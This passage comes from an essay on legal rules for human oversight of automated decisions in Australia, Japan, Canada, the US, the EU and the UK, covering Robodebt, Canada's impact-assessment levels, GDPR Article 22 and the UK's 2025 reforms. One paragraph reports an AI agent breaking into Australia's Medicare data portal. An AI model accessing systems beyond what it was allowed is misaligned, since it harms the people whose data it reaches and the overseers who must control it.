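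According to the explanation beneath that sentence, a company would have had to ensure that people could understand the system, oversee it and intervene where necessary, at every stage from development to use. The overseer would have needed access to information about the outputs and enough training to judge their accuracy. The department acknowledged that real-time involvement may be impractical or even make a system less reliable. In such cases, developers were to design the system so that a person could review its operation afterwards and reverse a decision.

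An employer using the CV software could therefore have let it reject applicants automatically, as long as a qualified person could reopen the rejections. The seventh guardrail would have let rejected applicants complain and required the employer to make someone responsible for human intervention when they did. The tenth would have required an assessment certifying compliance. In 2024 the department asked for views on whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, framework legislation or a new AI Act, so the means of enforcement had not been decided.

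Australia's National AI Centre published its voluntary *Guidance for AI adoption* in October 2025. It replaced the ten guardrails of an earlier voluntary standard with six practices, the last of which is "Maintain human control". Under the guidance, companies should train anyone who oversees or uses an AI system to recognise its limits and failures and to know when to intervene, and developers should build in ways to intervene.

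The National AI Centre's guidance is most detailed on switching a system off. A company should decide in advance what would justify termination, who would be in charge of it and whether an essential service depends on the system. It should also keep another way to carry out critical functions. China's 2021 Norms give humans a right to terminate AI at any time but don't address the harm this could cause, for example if a hospital's scheduling system shut down. The Centre asks companies to plan for such harm, although it can't require them to.

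On 2 December 2025 the Australian government released its National AI Plan and abandoned the mandatory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, argued that Australia's largely technology-neutral laws already covered many AI risks and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. A new AI Safety Institute would test systems and advise those regulators. The government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

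Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the pause gave business what it wanted, though the plan also made some concessions to unions.

The policy changed again within eight months. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, which White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes as a shift away from voluntary instruments. A new Office of AI will draft the standards, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation should reach parliament in early 2027. On 10 November Albanese announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies. Xinhua's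 *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the companies' main duties as allowing independent evaluation of their models, keeping security controls in place throughout development and use, and rapidly reporting incidents.

None of those three duties would require an employer to have a person check the CV software. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* describes the July standards as broader than the 2024 guardrails and not a revival of them. As of early December 2026, Australia is moving towards binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but the general oversight practice for companies that use AI remains voluntary.

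### Robodebt and the protection of ordinary law

Australia had already seen the serious harm that can result when a government automates decisions about people without a proper check. The scheme popularly known as *Robodebt*, which sought to recover alleged overpayments of welfare benefits, began in 2015 and moved online in 2016, about three years before the AI Ethics Principles. It calculated debts with a simple fixed formula rather than AI.

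Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The formula divided a person's annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December without claiming benefits, then studied from January to June with no income and claimed benefits. The formula would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. She would therefore appear to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits and failed to report it, although she had reported everything correctly.

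Staff had used tax data to look for overpayments for years, but they normally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. An officer could ask the employer for payroll records to work out what the person had earned each fortnight. The online system removed most of that work. It sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income, sometimes for years long past. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, it generally calculated the debt by averaging. The department had been carrying out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and at the scheme's height it started about that many a week.

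Returning cases to staff wouldn't necessarily have helped. In the first phase of the scheme, from 2015, staff handled the cases themselves and still applied the averaging formula when people didn't respond. An officer who approves each debt but is told to accept averages as proof will approve the false ones too. The scheme lacked a safeguard requiring evidence of what the person had actually earned.

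The law already required this. A government lawyer had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably inconsistent with social security legislation, which calculated benefits from fortnightly income. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly overturned debts that rested on averaging alone. The department didn't appeal, so no court ruled on the question, and the department kept averaging other people's income.

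The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a former student, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government had taken her tax refund to pay the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not establish that she owed the money. The declaration rested on ordinary administrative law, under which an official may demand money only if the conditions in the statute are met, whatever technology the official used.

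When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid that money and agreed to pay A$112 million in the settlement. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry helped reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

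The AI Ethics Principles would probably have done little for these people even if the government had published them earlier. The debts were calculated with a formula rather than AI, and officials could have pointed out that staff were able to review a debt on request. Administrative law protected people without any rule about algorithms, but only after a claimant was willing to sue, and more than three years after the online launch. By then some people had spent years paying off debts they never owed.

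The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Three years after the inquiry, that framework was not yet in place. In July 2026, ministers listed a framework to regulate the government's own automated decision-making among their AI safety priorities, according to Fraser (2026).

### A Japanese statute without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act places no duty of human oversight on companies. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, supply or use AI must strive to use it actively to make their work more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with AI measures taken by national and local government.

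Under the statute, a bank is therefore expected to try to use more AI, but not to have anyone check the loan applications that AI rejects. If the rejections harm customers, Article 16 lets the government study what happened and give the bank guidance or advice. The article also permits "other necessary measures", which might include naming a company publicly. The Act contains no fines or other penalties. Customers would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy, discrimination in particular sectors or compensation for damage.

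The specific advice is in the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first issued in April 2024 and have since revised. The guidelines ask companies to consider bringing in human judgment at appropriate times, so that AI does not decide alone and produce unfair results. They also warn about automation bias and recommend keeping systems controllable by people, in proportion to the likelihood and seriousness of harm. At the bank, for example, a loan officer might review borderline refusals. But the bank would also comply with the first request if it considered a human check and decided against it.

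The Act arguably gives the guidelines a little more force. Article 13 directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures, so a company that ignored official guidelines might be breaching its duty to cooperate. But the Act sets no penalty for that breach, so the practical difference is small.

### Whether companies follow voluntary rules

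Governments can revise guidance quickly. IMDA released a new version of its agent framework four months after the first, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. Statutes usually take longer, although Japan's parliament passed its AI Act in only about three months, perhaps because the Act required so little. Much of Australia's delay came from policy changes and would have occurred even if the law had been easy to draft.

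The need for flexibility is a stronger argument against some binding oversight rules than others. A law requiring a human to approve every AI decision would have made Grab's trip allocation impossible, and PDPC lists high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as other cases where a human in the loop would not work. But the guardrail that Australia dropped allowed later review and reversal where live oversight was impractical, so the need for flexibility can't by itself explain why the rule had to be voluntary.

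There is little evidence of how widely companies use the guidance. According to Computer Weekly, the Singaporean bank DBS considered the harm matrix when it introduced an AI model to detect money laundering, and chose a human on the loop. X0PA, a recruitment software company, told IMDA that people make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection. These accounts come from companies that agreed to serve as examples, so they show that a willing company can apply the advice, but not how many others do or whether the recruiters at X0PA's customers ever disagree with the ranking.

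The *Responsible AI Index 2024*, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant produced for Australia's National AI Centre, found that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but rated only 29% as doing so. The gap doesn't measure human oversight alone, but it suggests that many companies would sincerely report compliance with principles they were not following, and there is no good way to detect this in a voluntary scheme without outside checks.

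Government bodies don't always do better. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, noted that results from the public sector's own AI transparency measures "have not been great" so far.

The strongest objection to voluntary guidance is that organisations may not follow it when doing so is costly or embarrassing. Australia's National AI Centre asks organisations to report serious AI incidents to the relevant regulators or the public within a reasonable time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government now wants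 the power to penalise companies that fail to report such breaches quickly.

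## Canada's directive on automated decisions in government

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is binding on federal departments but does not apply to private companies. A department must complete a risk questionnaire before it launches a system that helps decide people's cases, and the score determines whether a human has to make the final decision. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated companies, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

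### Whom the directive binds

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, issued the directive under its powers in the Financial Administration Act. The directive therefore works like an employer's instruction to staff. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let the Board respond to a breach with any measure the Act allows. It set no fines and gave the public no right to enforce the directive.

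The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have significantly modified since then. The system must also replace or assist human judgment, and must make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive exempts research but covers pilots that affect real applicants.

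The directive has considerable gaps. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the child benefit, because of the agency's founding statute. The Armed Forces are also outside the directive, although the Department of National Defence is covered. National security systems are exempt, and other departments can ask a review board to excuse them from particular requirements.

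The directive covers systems that use no AI, which matters for schemes like Australia's Robodebt. The guide excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging formula, even if a department had described it as a calculation, because no statute prescribed the formula and it replaced an officer's judgment about what a person had earned.

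### Four levels, two human roles

The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft prepared for that amendment, describes the human role at each level like this:

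| Level | Score | Human role | Who approves the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system can decide alone; people help check its quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Same as Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | A human reviews the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
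| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Same as Level III | Treasury Board |

The directive requires a human in the loop only at Level III and above. At lower levels, a system can refuse a benefit without anyone looking at the case, as long as staff can reverse the refusal.

The 2023 text divided the lower and higher levels at the same point but required less at both. It didn't mention overrides at the lower levels, and at the higher levels it required a human decision but not a human check of the system's output. The 2024 draft also has departments record overrides and use them to find faults, and it requires recurring staff training at Levels III and IV. These requirements come fairly close to meaningful human involvement, although the draft sets no minimum time for a review.

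### Scoring a benefits tool

Suppose a department wants software that reads claims for disability benefits, picks out the straightforward ones and recommends whether to approve them. The maximum scores below are real, but the department's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 3 |
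| Impact | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

A score of 90 out of 169 is 53%, which puts the tool at Level III, so an official must make the final decision on every claim.

The department can also earn up to 77 points for consulting people and reducing risks. If it earns at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from its risk score. If it has 61 points, one short of the 62 it needs, adding an audit trail worth two points would lower its risk score from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. The tool would then move to Level II, where the software could refuse claims by itself.

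The same thing would happen to any system with a risk score between about 87 and 99. There is a case for rewarding departments that take precautions, and 80% is a demanding threshold. But the deduction lets a department use an audit trail, which helps people reconstruct a mistake afterwards, in place of an official who reads the file and might prevent the mistake.

Another weakness of the instructions is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If the department had bought its software from a supplier and couldn't answer questions worth six points, its original score would fall from 90 to 84, or just under 50%, which would place it at Level II. Requiring the highest-scoring option would make more sense, since a department that understands its software poorly is less able to catch the software's errors.

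Some checks limit this. The department must complete the questionnaire again before launch and publish the final version. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that outside experts must review systems at Level II and above. These reviewers might well question a large number of unknown answers.

### When an officer formally decides

The immigration department, one of the directive's heaviest users, rates most of its tools at the lower impact levels. It had published seven assessments by late 2023, all at Level II, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a question from a member of Parliament.

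One of these tools handles applications for visitor records, which let visitors extend their stay. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics to help IRCC officers process visitor records*, the tool identifies routine applications and can decide that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The tool sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers for full assessment. For visitor visas, the department's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that a share of the automatic eligibility approvals also goes to officers for full review. This helps the department find errors that an officer might miss when the software has already declared someone eligible.

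At Level II, the directive doesn't require an officer to make the final decision in any of these cases. Some tools already approve applications without an officer, including the system for electronic travel authorisations. The government told Parliament in June 2023 that only an officer can refuse an application, according to the record on openparliament.ca. This protection is valuable, but it comes from the department's practice, and the directive alone would not preserve it. Automating refusals would require a new assessment, which might not reach Level III.

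Under its scope guide, the directive formally covers any system that sorts cases or gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. Including these systems is sensible because reviewers often defer to a machine's recommendations. A department must assess such a system and tell applicants about it, although the officer's role may not change.

In practice, it is harder to tell which systems the directive covers. According to the guide, it covers software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the software derived, but not software that sorts them by age or province under rules set in legislation. Systems that rely on rules officers write from experience fall between these, and the guide says they could be in scope. Yet the immigration department lists its study permit triage tool as needing no assessment, even though the tool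 assigns files to officers under rules that officers wrote.

The department reasons, in the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, that an assessment isn't required for tools that don't "recommend or make" a decision about a client. The directive originally used that test, but since 2023 it has also covered a "related assessment about a client". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* had found in 2022 that the line between recommending and deciding was causing confusion. The department could still argue that choosing which officer gets a file isn't an assessment of anyone. That argument is reasonable if the tool only balances workloads, but much weaker if it affects how closely an officer reads the file or how long the applicant waits.

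### How many systems have an assessment

Departments were slow to publish assessments under the directive. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* found only one in the directive's early days and reported that National Defence had skipped an assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 in spring 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August.

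By then, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University had identified about 300 automated tools in the federal government. Many were research projects, older systems or simple chatbots that the directive doesn't cover, so it would be wrong to conclude that over 90% of the tools were non-compliant. But if even one in ten was covered, departments should have published about 30 assessments.

The immigration department's record is easier to check because it lists its tools. Based on that list and the 2023 answer to Parliament, published assessments cover 14 of the 20 tools. An assessment of one more is in progress. The department treats the other five as exempt: four triage tools and the travel authorisation system, which predates the requirement. It has continued to publish assessments, including one for study permit extensions released in November 2025, according to the Government of Canada's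 *Open Government Portal*.

In 2023 the department also reported that nobody had found it or any employee in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. This is mildly reassuring, but the government was evaluating itself, and a review based on the assessments a department has published could easily miss a tool that the department wrongly considers exempt.

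Outsiders can now use a public AI register, which the government launched in November 2025, to look for missing assessments. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled the first version partly from published assessments and partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. The government was still relying partly on these answers to list its own systems more than five years after compliance became compulsory.

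The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified gaps in peer review and uncertainty about when departments should release assessments, and the 2023 text required departments to release them before launching a system. The 2025 amendment aimed to strengthen monitoring and make senior officials more accountable. The draft would have required departments to send the Secretariat a summary of how each system meets the directive before launching it, which would have made a missing assessment harder to overlook.

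### What a refused applicant can do

An applicant who discovers that the immigration department never assessed its software can complain, but can't sue for a breach of the directive alone. The directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but it doesn't create a new way to do so.

The main way to challenge a decision is judicial review in the Federal Court. An immigration applicant needs the court's permission and normally has 15 days to apply after a decision made in Canada, or 60 days after one made abroad. The judge considers whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. If the applicant wins, another officer usually decides the case again and may still refuse it.

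In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook, software that brings information from many applications into a spreadsheet. Justice Henry Brown accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. He held that the issue was whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and ruled against the applicant.

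On that reasoning, a court is unlikely to overturn a refusal only because an assessment is missing. The approach works well if the officer's reasons show the software's influence. But suppose a tool marks a student's file as complex, and the officer reads it more sceptically and concludes that the student might not leave Canada. The written reasons could mention only the student's savings and family ties. They might look reasonable, and the judge would learn nothing about the tool's effect.

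Applicants have a better chance in court if the government withholds something they need to respond. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), a tribunal had taken refugee status away from two women, partly because officials had matched their photographs with those of Kenyan citizens. The women suspected that the border agency had used facial recognition, but the agency refused to disclose its method. Justice Avvy Go set aside the tribunal's decision. The women won on ordinary duties of fairness and the weakness of the evidence, and did not need the directive.

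The directive could still support a claim. Canadian courts can hold an authority to a procedure it has clearly promised, a principle the Supreme Court applied to government guidelines in *Agraira v. Canada* (2013). If no human reviewed a case handled by a Level III system, the applicant could argue that the department broke such a promise. Because the principle protects only procedure, the applicant could win a human decision but not a visa. The argument is much weaker at Level II, where the directive promises no human decision.

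### The American rules

The United States began with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an expressly non-binding document that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Its fifth principle, on human alternatives and fallback, was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a person instead, where appropriate, and to reach someone who could quickly correct an error. The opt-out went further than Canada's directive, which gives people no right to avoid the software. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025, with no repeal needed because it had no legal force.

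Some of its ideas had already become binding within the government. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies are run, issued a memorandum that required agencies to offer an opt-out from some AI decisions where practicable. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which dropped the opt-out but kept minimum practices for "high-impact" AI.

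The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where feasible, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

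This is vaguer about the human role than Canada's directive, since it doesn't specify when an official must make the final decision. It may also cover fewer tools than the directive, which includes those that produce summaries and risk scores. An agency could argue that a summary or score was only one of several things an officer considered, and so not a principal basis for the decision.

The American memorandum has a clearer penalty, though. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement the minimum practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must record the reasons, report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The second ground is broad, and the agency that wants to keep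 using the system decides whether it applies.

Agencies also decide which of their systems count as high-impact, and this probably matters more than the waivers. In inventories published in December 2024 under the earlier memorandum, they reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed 227 as affecting rights or safety, so the strictest requirements applied to about one use in eight.

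## The European and British right to human involvement in decisions

Unlike the Canadian and American rules, European data protection law binds companies as well as public authorities, and people can enforce it themselves. The rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Someone who thinks a bank has broken it can complain to the national data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for damage. The authority can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

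### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A bad film recommendation would fall well short, but the threshold isn't especially high. One of the leading cases concerns a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

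Companies and their customers mostly disagree over the word "solely" in Article 22. The article does not apply if a person took a real part in the decision, however much the software influenced the result. The GDPR doesn't specify how large that part must be.

The article has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

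A person can therefore be involved in making the decision or in reviewing it afterwards. Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer genuinely decides an application. If software refuses the application under one of the exceptions, a loan officer has to review it only if the applicant asks.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* A bank that automatically refuses loans without a valid exception is in breach even if no customer complains.

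### When a credit score is the decision

Companies could easily avoid the prohibition if one could calculate a score and another could have an employee act on it. The CJEU considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase the parts she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

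The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. Producing a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court set no percentage, but it accepted the German court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

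A credit agency's legal position therefore depends on how its clients use its scores, which the agency may not know. A score counts as a decision when a lender follows it almost every time, but probably not when a landlord weighs it against references and payslips.

OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it took more than five years to establish that Article 22 could cover her score. The CJEU sent her case back to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, which that court had already doubted.

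### Human steps that were only symbolic

The SCHUFA ruling concerns the point at which a decision happens. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already looked more directly at human involvement when it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that humans made these decisions, because specialists in its Kraków office investigated the signals and two of them had to agree to close an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

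The Court of Appeal, however, held that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its staff had, and the drivers had never had a chance to speak to the people who were supposedly judging them. The second signature therefore added nothing, because the court had no evidence of what either signatory had contributed.

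In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to scores that the company used to manage its drivers, including one that estimated the probability of fraud. Both companies had to disclose more about how their systems worked. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court held it liable for about €584,000 in penalty payments.

### An explanation the person can use

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the company reached it. The CJEU ruled on this in a case that began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10 contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court then asked the CJEU what such information must contain.

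According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to that person's data, in a passage that the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the customer learned that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract, she could check whether the company had her address history right.

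Companies also can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes.

### A clerk who follows the score in 98 of 100 cases

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency and has a clerk decide every application. The clerk follows the score in 98 of 100 cases. Does Article 22 apply?

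The 98% figure doesn't settle the question, because clerks who behave quite differently can both reach it. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants have low scores. One clerk approves two of them and otherwise follows the score, so a low score leads to refusal in 18 cases out of 20. Another clerk refuses all 20, and also refuses two people with good scores. Both have followed the score 98 times, but with the second clerk a low score always leads to refusal, which is very close to the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. The bank would have a better argument with the first clerk, at 90%, though hardly a safe one.

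High agreement can also be innocent if the score is nearly always right, so the bank would need to show what the clerk did in the 98 cases as well as in the other two:

- the file contained information that the score did not use, such as a new employment contract, and the clerk opened it;
- the clerk had training in lending and knew what the score measures and where it tends to fail;
- applicants could explain themselves before the decision took effect;
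- the clerk could approve a low-scoring applicant without a manager's permission, and wouldn't lose a bonus for doing so;
- written reasons referred to the applicant's circumstances, and weren't the same sentence each time.

Time records would help too. A clerk who handles 40 files an hour has 90 seconds for each, enough to notice a missing payslip but probably not to question a score. This is not an official checklist. The second and third items come closest to what the Amsterdam court found missing at Uber, and the others would help address the same doubt.

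Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, whoever decides how and why to use personal data, in this case the bank, must be able to demonstrate that the use is lawful, fair and transparent. The Amsterdam court applied much the same reasoning when it counted the lack of evidence against Uber. A bank that keeps no record of its clerk's work is therefore in a weak position, even if the clerk is conscientious.

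The applicant still has to start the dispute. She can ask the bank whether its decision was automated. If the bank answers that a clerk decided, she cannot easily check this, and must complain or sue before anyone makes the bank produce its records.

If the clerk draws strongly on the score, the agency has itself made an automated decision under SCHUFA and needs its own exception, even though it has no contact with the clerk.

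### Britain turns a ban into a right to object

Britain kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new approach as "allow-with-safeguards".

| | EU | United Kingdom |
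| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects | Such decisions are lawful if the organisation provides safeguards |
| Permitted grounds | Contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent | Almost any lawful ground for using the data, including the organisation's own legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar limits remain |
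| Test for the human role | Left to the courts | "Meaningful human involvement" |
| Rights of the person affected | Human intervention, a hearing for their view, a way to contest, an explanation | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a way to contest |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |

A British online lender can now refuse applicants automatically to save time and money, provided that these benefits outweigh any harm to the applicants' interests and the lender offers the four safeguards. Before February, it needed the applicants' explicit consent, legal authorisation, or a contract that made automation necessary. The people most likely to lose from the change are those who never ask for a review, because a human sees only the refusals that applicants contest.

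The Act has changed the default, and in many more cases applicants must now start a review themselves. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's outlook on AI and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. That somewhat overstates the change, since the old exceptions already allowed much automated lending and the limits on sensitive data remain.

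The Act does improve on the old text in one respect, by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a purely formal signature doesn't count. Anyone applying the definition must also consider how far the decision rests on *profiling*, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. A credit score is profiling, so a British bank with our clerk would have to consider how much the score determined the outcome. The Act sets no limit on this reliance. Ministers can tighten or loosen the test by issuing regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but aren't bound by it, because the CJEU decided it after Britain had left the EU.

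For now, the most detailed reading of the test is a draft from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to the law firm Wiggin, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning.

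Recruitment shows why a broad meaning matters. If software removes 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 100, the 900 rejections are still solely automated. They would stop being so only if a person could influence each rejection before it took effect and had the authority to reverse it, according to the legal directory Chambers and Partners' account of the ICO's position. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

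### When an official really does decide

The British safeguards don't apply when human involvement is meaningful, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule fills part of this gap for decisions by public authorities. Under that rule, officials must take reasonable steps to obtain the information their decision requires. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' help. He lost, partly because he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without that help.

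Huq would extend this duty to the AI system. An official who relies heavily on a risk score should inquire into the system's reliability and suitability for the task, as well as the facts of the case. This is attractive because the official would have to know something about the tool, which Article 22 never quite requires. But no court has to accept the argument, and the existing test is lenient, since judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The duty also applies only to public bodies, so it would not help the bank's customers.

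### Parliament's committee on the human in the loop

The test of meaningful involvement drew criticism within months of taking effect. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* after an inquiry with ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The Committee found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention.

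According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the Committee also said that the reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This addition is sensible, because a knowledgeable and independent clerk who has to clear 40 files an hour would meet the Committee's description but still be unable to do the job.

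The Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for stronger UK GDPR rules against the misuse of automated decisions and for greater clarity about how the safeguards work. Most of its other recommendations would need a new AI Bill. Organisations would have to state when and how they use AI that can significantly affect people. High-risk systems would need approval before use, some uses would be illegal, and a single regulator could punish violations. The duties would apply to developers as well as the organisations that use their systems, which would help the bank in our example because it can't see how the score it buys is calculated.

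The report is not binding. The government had two months to respond, until 14 November, but had not done so by 1 December, when ten campaigners and researchers complained to the Prime Minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

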